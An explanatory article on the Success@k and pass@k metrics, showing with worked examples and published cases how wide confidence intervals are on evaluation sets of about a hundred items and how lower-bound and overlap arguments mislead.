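# Small evaluation sets and the uncertainty of Success@k results

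## What does Success@k measure, and why is it uncertain?

Success@k is the share of test questions for which at least one of a system's first k results is correct. Search engineers use it to score ranked lists of documents, and language model developers use it to score repeated attempts at a programming task. A Success@10 of 60% means that the first ten results included a correct one for 60% of the questions. These scores are often less precise than they look because many evaluation sets in AI and information retrieval hold about a hundred questions or fewer. At that size, a score can differ by ten percentage points from the value that a much larger set of the same kind would give.

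### Definition and names

An evaluation set is made up of items, each of which is one test question, query or task. For each item, a search system returns a ranked list, with the highest-scoring result at the top. A result is relevant if it meets the need behind the query. Human assessors usually judge relevance after the search has been run, but for some queries the right answer is known beforehand, such as when the task is to find a named airline's home page. The baseline is the system that a new one has to outperform.

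For a single query, as Craswell (2016), in *Success at n*, defines it, the measure equals 1 if the top n documents contain a relevant one and 0 otherwise. The score for a set is the mean of these ones and zeros:

Success@k = (number of items with at least one correct result in the first k) / (number of items)

Five invented queries are enough to show the working, here with k = 3:

| Query | Ranks of its relevant documents | Success@3 | Recall@3 |
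|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 8, 15, 40 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | its one relevant document is missing from the list | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 60% | 45% |

The last column shows recall, the share of a query's relevant documents that reach the top k. The two means differ because only one of query 2's four relevant documents reaches the top three, which gives it a Success@3 of 1 but a recall of 0.25. When every query has exactly one relevant document, the two measures are equal.

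That coincidence probably explains some of the confusion over names. Hit@k and hit rate are the same measure as Success@k, and *SeedER* (2026), a paper on searching knowledge graphs, defines Hit@k and Recall@k separately, as above. But *ColBERTv2* (Santhanam, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) notes that some researchers use the name Recall@5 for Success@5, even in tests where several passages may contain the answer. The confusion is worse in recommender systems. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports a published evaluation with a hit rate above one, which is impossible for a share, because the code averaged the number of correct predictions per user. The accompanying paper defined the measure differently, and the source it cited for the definition gave the formula for recall. A reader therefore has to check which formula was used under any of these names.

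The measure suits the searcher Craswell describes, who does not need many relevant documents, will look through up to n results, and is disappointed only if all of them are useless. Mean precision at n, the average share of the top n results that are relevant, may not show how often that happens. Suppose one engine returns two relevant documents in the top ten for every query, and another returns four for half the queries and none for the rest. Both have a mean precision of 20%, but their Success@10 is 100% and 50%, respectively.

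Web search made this searcher important. *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004) recounts a debate in April 2000 at which people from Google, AltaVista and other search companies objected to the tests of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. The tests assumed a user collecting a range of documents on a topic, and the companies argued that most web searches were nothing like that. In 2001 TREC added a task in which the system had to find one particular home page. *Machine Learning Approach for Homepage Finding Task* (Xi and Fox, 2001) reported a method that placed the correct page in the top ten for about 84% of 145 test queries, against 59% without machine learning. By 2004 Hawking and Craswell were listing "success at n", or S@n, among the track's typical measures, and *The retrieval effectiveness of search engines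 on navigational queries* (2015) gives 1, 5 and 10 as the usual cutoffs for navigational queries. According to the blog The Noisy Channel, the retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees proposed in 2004 to count the failures instead, using the percentage of queries with no relevant result in the top ten, which equals 100% minus Success@10.

### A ranked list or repeated attempts

In code generation, the k results are usually separate tries at the same problem. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used an early version of the measure to evaluate a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs. Its "success rate at B" is the fraction of test examples for which the system produces an accepted program within B trials, where each trial consists of compiling a program and running it on public test cases. The rate reached 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with about 25% for the single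 most probable translation. The trials still resembled a ranked list, because the basic search tried candidate programs in order of decreasing probability.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) use a measure called pass@k, which they credit to Kulal and colleagues. It is Success@k with attempts in place of ranks. The model generates k samples for each problem, with some randomness in each, and the problem counts as solved if any sample passes the unit tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, their model Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Estimating pass@k well requires more than k samples per problem and a special formula.

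The two uses differ in how much a success helps the user. A person can skim ten search results and pick the good one, but with a hundred programs, somebody or something has to identify the one that works. Chen and colleagues therefore describe pass@k as the best of k samples, as picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one correct function within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When they chose a single sample without the oracle, keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, the figure fell to 44.5%.

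Pass@k also does not reward consistency. A companion measure, pass^k, counts an item only if all k attempts succeed, and the two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), with 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each, a Gemini model fully passed 19 tasks at least once (76%) but none all eight times (0%). An Opus model passed 17 at least once (68%) and 6 every time (24%). Gemini therefore ranks higher on pass@8, though by only two tasks, and Opus ranks higher on pass^8. Which is the better banking agent depends on whether a failed attempt has consequences.

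### The choice of k

Raising k can never lower the score. Once a correct result has appeared in the first three, it is also in the first ten, or, in the terms of *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a task stays covered once any of its first k attempts succeeds. (This holds for one fixed list or one fixed sequence of attempts. Chen and colleagues used different sampling settings for small and large k, because more varied samples help when only one has to be right.)

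Success@k can rise a lot as k increases. In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) tested a theorem search engine on 111 queries. One version found the right theorem in first place for 17.1% of them, in the top ten for 38.7% and in the top twenty for 45.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of their baselines, also scored 17.1% at k = 1, but only 27.0% at k = 20. The two therefore tie at k = 1, and the new engine leads by 18 points at k = 20. Comparing Gemini's score at k = 20 with the new engine's at k = 1 would wrongly put Gemini about ten points ahead. Scores at different k are not comparable, even for the same queries, so anyone claiming a lead has to state the k.

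At very large k, Success@k no longer distinguishes between systems. A program that draws 100 documents at random from a collection of 1,000, ten of them relevant, finds at least one relevant document about 65% of the time. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) therefore recommends dividing the observed success rate by the rate expected from chance. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) makes a similar point about repeated attempts. It notes that brute-force search solves everything given unlimited candidates and an unlimited budget, so the gap between two methods shrinks and becomes less informative as the budget grows.

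### Item noise and run noise

If a system succeeds on 60 of 100 queries and the grading is right, its Success@k on those queries in that run is exactly 60%. The figure becomes uncertain when someone uses it to estimate anything beyond that, such as the system's performance on next week's queries or in the next run.

Hawking and Craswell wanted test queries to represent real users' needs, so each query stands in for many others. The 111 theorem queries came from three mathematicians who described results they remembered, mostly in algebraic geometry, analysis and partial differential equations. On another day they would have remembered other theorems, some easier to find and some harder, and the same engine would have scored differently. Item noise is the uncertainty that comes from having drawn these items and not others.

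An example adapted from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows how the choice of tasks can change the score. Suppose three quarters of all tasks are hard for an agent, which succeeds on them 20% of the time, and the remaining quarter are easy, with 80% success. Over the whole population, the agent's single-attempt score is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. A random set of 100 tasks will seldom contain exactly 75 hard ones. It could easily contain 70, which gives an expected score of 38%, or 80, which gives 32%.

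The agent will not score exactly 38% on the first of those sets either, because it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. This second source of uncertainty is run noise, the variation between runs of one system on the same items. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls randomness in a model's output, to zero did not eliminate the variation. One agent still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to rounding, parallel computation and the batching of requests, among other things.

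A conventional search engine with a fixed index may return the same list every time, in which case its results have item noise but no run noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls item noise "data noise" and run noise "prediction noise", and imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The number right would typically change by about five from one draw of questions to the next, so a lead of two is no evidence of a better model.

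There is no item noise when only the exact items in the set matter, because those items are then the whole population. Wang's examples are a driving-theory test with a published list of questions and a set of specific open problems that someone wants solved. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Milletarì and Kundu show that extra attempts can make the uncertainty about the benchmark's own mean arbitrarily small, but that performance on unseen tasks remains uncertain even with perfect knowledge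 of the benchmark tasks.

They also warn that treating the items as independent random draws is an assumption, a caution that applies to nearly every calculation of item noise. Three mathematicians writing down theorems from memory did not draw at random from all the searches that mathematicians make. The usual statistics account for chance variation in random sampling, but they cannot correct a set with the wrong mix of items.

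Two quantities describe that luck. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. In Wang's example, it is about five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured score, built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Any single interval either contains the true value or misses it, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone.

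### A running example

Suppose that a team has built a search system, A, and wants to know whether it beats the baseline, B. The team runs both on the same 100 queries with the same k. A succeeds on 60 and B on 50, and the results cross as follows:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| A fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A's lead of ten percentage points comes entirely from the 26 discordant queries, those on which exactly one system succeeds. A succeeds on 18 of these and B on 8, while on the other 74 queries both succeed or both fail. The same scores of 60% and 50% could also arise from only ten discordant queries, with A succeeding on all of them, or from as many as 90, with A succeeding on 50 and B on 40. The evidence that A is better is far stronger with ten discordant queries than with 90, but a results table that gives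 only the two scores does not distinguish these cases.

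## How wide is the uncertainty with about a hundred items?

With 60 successes on 100 queries, system A's score has a standard error of about five percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 69%. The interval is this wide almost entirely because there are only 100 queries. The choice of formula moves the ends of the interval by less than a point when the score is near the middle of the scale, but it matters much more when the score is near 0% or 100%.

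### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose that A would succeed on a share p of all the queries of this kind that users might send. A query drawn at random then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average score is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of successes on n queries has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

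standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, the usual practice is to substitute the measured score. This gives √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points, for A and 5.0 points for B. The standard error is largest at a score of 50%. With 100 items, it is 4.0 points at 80% and 2.2 points at 95%. Each item scores 0 or 1 whatever the cutoff k is, so a higher k changes the standard error only by raising the score.

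If the system runs once on each item, the formula covers run noise as well as item noise. The probability p that a randomly drawn item succeeds in one attempt already accounts for both the choice of item and the randomness of the run.

About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the half-width of a 95% interval (the distance from its middle to either end) is roughly two standard errors. The half-widths below are in percentage points and come from the Wilson method, which refines this rule.

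| Items | Standard error at a score of 50% | Half-width at 50% | Half-width at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The interval's width is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many items. Going from 100 items to 400 cuts the half-width from 9.6 percentage points to 4.9, and a half-width of one point would take about 9,600 items.

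Related items provide less evidence than the same number of independent items. If 100 queries came in 20 groups of five, and a system always succeeded or failed on a whole group, the set would be only as informative as 20 independent queries, and the half-width at a 50% success rate would be 20 points. Real groups, such as several questions about one document, usually fall between this case and full independence.

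### How large evaluation sets are

Small sets are common partly because good items are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. Alexander and colleagues asked a second mathematician to check each of their 111 query-theorem pairs. They concede that the set is small but say its size is typical of mathematical retrieval.

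Elsewhere in retrieval, developers shrink large sets on purpose. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) describes NanoBEIR, which cuts each dataset in the BEIR benchmark to about 50 queries so that people can rerun it often during development.

The table gives the size of some well-known sets and the half-width for a system that scores 50%. The counts from Bowyer and colleagues date from early 2025.

| Evaluation set | What it tests | Items | Half-width (points) | Source of the count |
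|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBEIR, each dataset | text retrieval | about 50 | 13 | Tateno |
| LeanSearch | search in a library of formal proofs | 50 | 13 | Alexander and colleagues |
| ARQMath-3 | retrieval of answers to mathematical questions | 78 | 11 | Alexander and colleagues |
| AIME | competition mathematics | 15 | 23 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | about 300 | 6 | Bowyer and colleagues |
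| MLE-bench | agents in machine learning competitions | 75 | 11 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench | agents at a command line | under 100 | about 10 or more | Wang |
| SWE-bench Verified | agents repairing software | 500 | 4 | Bowyer and colleagues |

A benchmark's total size can also make its category scores look more precise than they are. The n in the formula is the number of items behind the particular score. FrontierMath's 300 or so problems fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, averaged 55 examples per task, and a score on 55 items has a half-width of up to 13 points however large the whole benchmark is.

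Many small sets together can still rank systems well. Tateno's benchmark combines 551 cut-down retrieval tasks, and its overall ranking of models has a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with each of three larger benchmarks, where 1 would mean an identical order. But that ranking averages results over many tasks, and even with such a high correlation, models next to each other could be in a different order on a larger benchmark. On any one 50-query dataset, a model's Success@k remains uncertain by about 13 points.

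Another defense of small samples, specific to agent benchmarks, is that nobody can pass the tasks by guessing. Wang partly agrees, since a model that solved an important open problem would need no further sample. But success on such problems is so unlikely that a test made up of them would usually produce only zeros, which would be uninformative. Once systems pass a fair share of the tasks, Wang applies the ordinary statistical standard. I think this is mathematically right, because the variance formula, p(1 − p)/n, is the same whether the items are multiple-choice questions or week-long engineering jobs.

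### Five ways to compute the interval

The textbook interval, called the normal or Wald interval, is the measured score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For A, that is 60 ± 9.6, or 50.4% to 69.6%. The method relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper). Under that theorem, the distribution of an average of independent results approaches a bell-shaped normal curve as the number of results grows. The method's weakness is that it computes the standard error as if the measured score were the true one.

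Edwin Wilson's method of 1927 avoids that assumption. It considers every possible true value p and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, using the standard error that p itself would produce. If A's true score were 50.2%, for instance, the standard error would be 5.0 points and the measured 60% would be 9.8 points away, which is just inside the limit. At the upper end, a true score of 69.1% would have a standard error of only 4.6 points, and 60% would again be just inside. The Wilson interval for A is therefore 50.2% to 69.1%. With x successes on n items and z = 1.96, the general formula is

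(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

This interval is centered on the score the system would have with 1.92 extra successes and 1.92 extra failures, which is 59.6% for A. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull's shortcut is to round these to two extra successes and two extra failures, then use the textbook formula. For A, 62 out of 104 gives an interval of 50.2% to 69.0%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Agresti–Coull interval for sets of more than 40 items because it is the simplest of the good methods.

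The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible number of successes, instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the true score at which the probability of 60 or more successes is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the true score at which the probability of 60 or fewer is 2.5%. For A, these limits are 49.7% and 69.7%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true score, but the interval is wider than necessary, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". Its lower limit is below B's score of 50% and Wilson's is above it, but comparing A's interval with B's score is a poor way to compare the systems.

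A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each true score was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all scores from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the distribution after the test is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The middle 95% of Beta(61, 41) runs from 50.2% to 69.1%, the same as Wilson's interval to one decimal place. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing A's true score, given the prior.

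The bootstrap draws 100 items with replacement from the 100 in the set, computes the score, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. It is useful for measures that have no simple formula but adds little for Success@k. If 60 of the 100 items are successes, the number of successes in each resample follows a binomial distribution with p = 60%, and the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 50 to 69. Like the normal interval, the bootstrap has the weakness of treating the measured score as the true one.

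The consequences appear at higher scores:

| Method | 60 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 50.4 to 69.6 | 93.7 to 100.3 | 100 to 100 |
| Wilson | 50.2 to 69.1 | 91.5 to 99.0 | 96.3 to 100 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 49.7 to 69.7 | 91.5 to 99.4 | 96.4 to 100 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 50.2 to 69.1 | 91.6 to 98.9 | 96.4 to 99.97 |
| Bootstrap | 50 to 69 | 93 to 100 | 100 to 100 |

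### Scores of 0% and 100%

When a system succeeds on every item, the estimated standard error is zero, so the normal interval shrinks to a single point. The bootstrap interval does too, because every resample contains only successes. At 97 successes out of 100, the normal interval extends past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for language models on a 20-question tool-use test and the 15-question 2025 AIME exam, and found some normal intervals with zero width and others that extended beyond the possible range.

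A simple rule, the rule of three, covers these cases. If a system's true failure rate is q, its chance of succeeding on all n items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report an operation without complications in more than 30 patients. With 100 queries, the true score could still be as low as about 97% if the system succeeds on all of them, or as high as about 3% if it succeeds on none.

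The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson limits in the table are slightly lower than 97% because those methods allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. Below about 30 items, the exact equation is safer than the rule of three. In the banking test, a Gemini model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times and never passed the same task all eight times. Solving (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 11% for its true pass^8.

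The usual Bayesian interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end, so after 100 successes out of 100 its upper limit is 99.97%, which excludes a true success rate of 100%. Brown and colleagues, who use a slightly different prior, set the upper limit to 100% in this case.

### How often the intervals contain the true score

A nominal 95% interval may contain the true score less than 95% of the time. Brown and colleagues found that the normal interval's coverage varies erratically as p and n change. With 100 items, coverage is 95.2% if the true score is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. This happens because 100 items allow only 101 different scores, and therefore only 101 different intervals. The interval for six successes ends at 10.65%, so it contains a true score of 10.6% but misses one of 10.7%. Six successes come up about 4% of the time, which accounts for the drop in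 coverage.

More items do not always improve the normal interval's coverage. At a true score of 20%, the coverage is 94.6% with 30 items and 92.8% with 98. With 40 items and a true score of 50%, it is only 91.9%, even though the expected numbers of successes and failures are both 20, above the minimum of five or ten that textbooks often call safe.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods by simulating benchmark results. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0% and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each score at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and counted how often each method's interval contained the true score. At 100 items, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap intervals also fell short, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% even in the smallest sets.

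The Bayesian method had an advantage in this test because the simulation drew its true scores from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. With true scores drawn from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small sets, though the problem soon faded as the number of items grew. Wilson's method uses no prior, so its good result is stronger evidence than the Bayesian method's.

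The 92.5% is an average over the whole scale, and the shortfall is far from even. The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage with 100 items at any chosen true score:

| True score | Coverage of the normal interval | Coverage of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 94% |
| 60% | 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 93% | 94% |
| 95% | 88% | 97% |

The two methods are equally reliable for systems like A and B, but the normal interval is unreliable on benchmarks that are nearly solved or nearly impossible.

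This largely reconciles Bowyer and colleagues with Wang, who accepts the normal approximation for sets of more than about 100 items. Wang offers that figure as a working rule, without a coverage test. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues stop at 100 items, so they provide no direct evidence about larger sets, although the paper advises against normal intervals below "a few hundred" items. Bowyer and colleagues also decline to name a number above which the normal interval becomes safe, because it would depend on the context. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to apply and perform no worse on large sets, so there is little reason to use anything but the Wilson interval for a single Success@k score, whatever the size of the set.

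*Computing Confidence Intervals for Common IR Measures* (Soboroff, 2014) is more favorable to the standard methods. The study took the official submissions to eight retrieval test collections, with 50 to 150 queries each, and treated each system's scores as a complete population with a known mean. It drew 1,000 samples from each population and counted how often the intervals contained that mean. Standard intervals based on Student's t distribution, which is slightly wider than the normal curve in small samples, contained the mean 94% to 95% of the time on average. So did simple bootstrap intervals, but those from a variant called bootstrap-t contained it only about 90% of the time.

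Most of Soboroff's measures were unlike Success@k. Average precision, for example, gives each query a score anywhere between 0 and 1, according to how high its relevant documents rank, and averages of such scores have fewer of the jumps that come from counting ones and zeros. Coverage was poor, however, for systems that scored zero on most queries, because many samples then contained only zeros and produced intervals of zero length. Bowyer and colleagues found the same failure at the ends of the scale. Soboroff recommends the bootstrap where no statistical software is available, while Bowyer and colleagues advise against it. For Success@k, the case against it is better.

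None of these formulas accounts for similarity between items. Bowyer and colleagues ran a second simulation in which questions came in groups of related difficulty, as happens when several questions are about the same passage of text. Intervals that ignored the groups contained the true score too rarely. Intervals based on the normal distribution, with a standard correction for grouping, had the same problem on small sets. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at all set sizes.

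### A published case: searching for theorems

The theorem search study is a good test of what conclusions 111 queries can support, because its percentages convert back into whole numbers of queries. The table gives the 95% Wilson interval for each percentage. The reranker is a second model that reorders the engine's top 100 candidates.

| System and measure | Successes out of 111 | Score | 95% interval |
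|---|---|---|---|
| New engine, Success@20 | 50 | 45.0% | 36.1% to 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Success@20 | 30 | 27.0% | 19.6% to 36.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search, Success@20 | 22 | 19.8% | 13.5% to 28.2% |
| New engine, Success@1 | 19 | 17.1% | 11.2% to 25.2% |
| New engine with reranker, Success@1 | 21 | 18.9% | 12.7% to 27.2% |

The engine's lead at k = 20 is well supported. Its interval lies entirely above those of both baselines, though only narrowly above Gemini's. Requiring separate intervals is a demanding standard, because a difference can be well established even when two intervals overlap a little. Gemini's lead over ChatGPT is much less certain. It found eight more theorems, but their intervals mostly overlap.

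The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the queries are not fully independent. The target theorems came from a small number of authors whose work the three mathematicians knew well, so an engine that handles one author's style badly may fail on several of that author's theorems. The lead of 20 queries over Gemini is large enough to allow for somewhat wider intervals.

The reranker's improvement at k = 1, from 17.1% to 18.9%, is a net gain of two queries, from 19 to 21, and a slightly different set could easily have erased it. Alexander and colleagues cite this gain, along with a rise in another ranking measure, as confirming that the reranker picks up finer distinctions of meaning. Their results contain better evidence for this, since the reranker also raised the number of queries with the right theorem in the top ten from 43 to 48 and the number with the right paper in first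 place from 27 to 36.

Counts also make errors easier to spot. The paper's results table gives arXiv's own search a Success@20 of 2.7% for finding the right paper. That is three queries out of 111, but the accompanying text gives the number of papers found as two.

The same conversion shows wide uncertainty in the study's smaller experiments, which varied the information a language model received when it summarized each theorem for the search index. The scores in these experiments are all consistent with a set of 76 queries, for which a score of about a third has a half-width of ten points. With the theorem alone, the engine put the right result first for 26 queries. Adding the paper's abstract lowered this to 24, and adding its first section instead raised it to 28. The researchers write that performance "falters" with the abstract, but at k = 1 the difference is only two queries.

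## Does a lower bound above the baseline show that a system is better?

A 95% confidence interval that starts above the baseline's score usually doesn't show that a new system is better, though it is commonly used to argue this. The baseline's true score may be higher than its measured score. System A succeeded on 60 of 100 queries, so its Wilson interval starts at 50.2%, just above baseline B's score of 50%. But B's score also comes from only 100 queries, and its interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

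### Testing the difference

If two systems run on separate sets of items, the errors in their scores are independent. The variances of independent errors add up, even when one score is subtracted from the other, so

standard error of the difference = √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

For A and B, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0024 + 0.0025) = 0.07, or seven percentage points. A's lead of ten points is z = 10/7 = 1.43 standard errors. If the systems were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time. This probability is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which requires a z of at least 1.96.

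This is the unpaired two-proportion test. (Estimating one common success rate for both systems gives almost the same result, z = 1.42.) The test ignores that A and B answered the same 100 queries. A paired test uses that information and is usually more sensitive. The p-value of 0.15 therefore means only that the two scores alone are weak evidence of a difference, and it does not show that A and B are equally good.

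The lower-bound argument has a much higher error rate than its 95% suggests. Suppose two equally good systems each have a true score near 50% and are tested on separate sets of 100 items. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so the new system is declared better if it leads by more than 1.96 × 5 = 9.8 points. But the difference between the scores has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the new system gets such a lead by chance 8.3% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. If we would declare whichever system leads by that much better, the error rate is about one in six. With 1,000 items for the baseline and 100 for the new system, the 8.3% falls to 3.1%.

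B's score is uncertain in the same way as A's. Both are exact counts of successes on these queries, 50 for B and 60 for A, but only estimates of performance on other queries.

A model may score differently when it is run again, even if its first score comes from a public leaderboard. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, gave an existing coding model further training and tested it on the 113 software tasks of the benchmark DeepSWE. The trained model solved 49. The leaderboard listed the original model at 31.0%, or 35 tasks, but it solved 30 when the researchers ran it themselves with the same agent software. The unpaired test gives p = 0.007 against the baseline of 30 and p = 0.052 against the baseline of 35. The trained model's Wilson lower bound, 34.6%, is above both baseline scores, so by the lower-bound argument the trained model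 is better in both comparisons. Mehta and colleagues instead apply an exact test to the two sets of results, and on DeepSWE they call only the gain over their own baseline run significant.

### How easily the bound moves

Even on its own terms, the claim about A depends on how one computes the bound:

| Lower bound for 60 successes out of 100 | Value | Above B's 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 99% interval | 47.1% | no |
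| Clopper–Pearson, 95% interval | 49.7% | no |
| Wilson, 95% interval | 50.2% | yes |
| Clopper–Pearson, one-sided 95% bound | 51.3% | yes |
| Wilson, one-sided 95% bound | 51.8% | yes |

A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% chance of error below the score, so it equals the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval. It suits a decision in which only an improvement matters, for example when the team will keep B whether A is equal or worse. The team has to choose it before seeing the results, because switching to it afterwards from a two-sided 95% interval doubles the accepted risk of wrongly declaring an improvement.

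Researchers also choose different confidence levels. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses 99% intervals to check whether a model is equally accurate for different groups. For comparison, it lists three clinical trials, two with 95% intervals and one with a 90% interval.

A change in the result of one query can also overturn the claim. If A had 59 successes, its Wilson lower bound would be 49.2%, which is below B's success rate. If B had 51 successes, its success rate would be above A's bound of 50.2%.

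### Published claims

Some published papers make this argument with an interval around the new system's score, and others with an interval around the baseline. In the second case, they check whether the new system's score falls outside the baseline's interval. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares human annotators with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and classification. It calls a model significantly different from the humans, at p < 0.05, if the model's score lies outside the human 95% interval.

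On a 45-item task of recognizing toxic comments, the humans scored 73.3%, with an interval from 59.0% to 84.0%. The best model scored 86.7% and was marked significant with an asterisk, but the unpaired test on those scores (33 and 39 correct answers) gives p = 0.11. On a 48-item task of recognizing emotions, the humans scored 45.8% and the best model scored 75.4%. The same rule gave a sound result there because the gap was much larger (p = 0.002).

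Ariel and Laban (2026) make the claim in its usual form in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, but for a failure rate, where higher is worse. In 35 of their benchmark's scenarios, the user wants only comfort and the model can fail by pressing advice on them. DeepSeek-V3 failed on 8 of the 35, or 22.9%, with a Wilson lower bound of 12.1%. The rate for the whole group of seven leading models was 8.2%. Ariel and Laban write that lower bounds above the group's rate confirm a difference "at the 95% level".

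That comparison wrongly treats the group's rate as exact and includes DeepSeek-V3 in the group. Without DeepSeek-V3, the group failed in 12 of 208 answers, or 5.8%. Fisher's exact test, an alternative to the z test for small counts, then gives p = 0.003. This p-value is approximate because the 208 answers are all to the same 35 scenarios. The conclusion still holds because the gap is wide and the baseline comes from about six times as many answers as DeepSeek-V3's own rate.

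### Overlapping intervals

The opposite mistake is to conclude from overlapping intervals that two systems do not differ. *CT Open* (2026), a platform for predicting clinical trial outcomes, includes a prompt that instructs a language model reading reported results to treat "overlapping confidence intervals between the comparator and experimental arms" as one sign of a non-significant result.

The algebra shows why this is wrong. Let the two scores have standard errors s₁ and s₂. Their 95% intervals are separate only if the difference is larger than

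1.96 × (s₁ + s₂)

but the difference is significant as soon as it is larger than

1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

The threshold for a significant difference is always lower than the threshold for separate intervals, because (s₁ + s₂)² equals s₁² + s₂² plus the positive term 2s₁s₂. With equal standard errors, the difference becomes significant at 2.77 standard errors, and the intervals separate at 3.92. Any difference between these two values is significant even though the intervals overlap.

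If A had succeeded on 65 queries, its Wilson interval would run from 55.3% to 73.6% and overlap with B's, which ends at 59.6%, yet the unpaired test would give p = 0.03. For two systems near 50% with 100 items each, a lead of 9.8 points puts the better system's lower bound above the other's score, 13.9 points makes the unpaired test significant, and 19.6 points separates the intervals. The lower-bound argument is therefore too lenient by about as much as requiring separate intervals is too strict.

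Intervals that don't overlap establish a difference between two independent results, by a stricter standard than the usual one. *BEACON* (2025), a study of language models that analyze descriptions of cybercrime, reports that an accuracy measure rose from 0.64 to 0.84 on 144 texts, with intervals of 0.58 to 0.70 and 0.79 to 0.89. These intervals are far enough apart that no finer test is needed.

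Overlapping intervals can also be a reason not to claim that one system is better. *VoLo* (2026) tested versions of a robot system in 42 trials each, found that the intervals overlapped heavily, and claimed no significant difference between the versions. Claiming that they perform equally well would need separate evidence.

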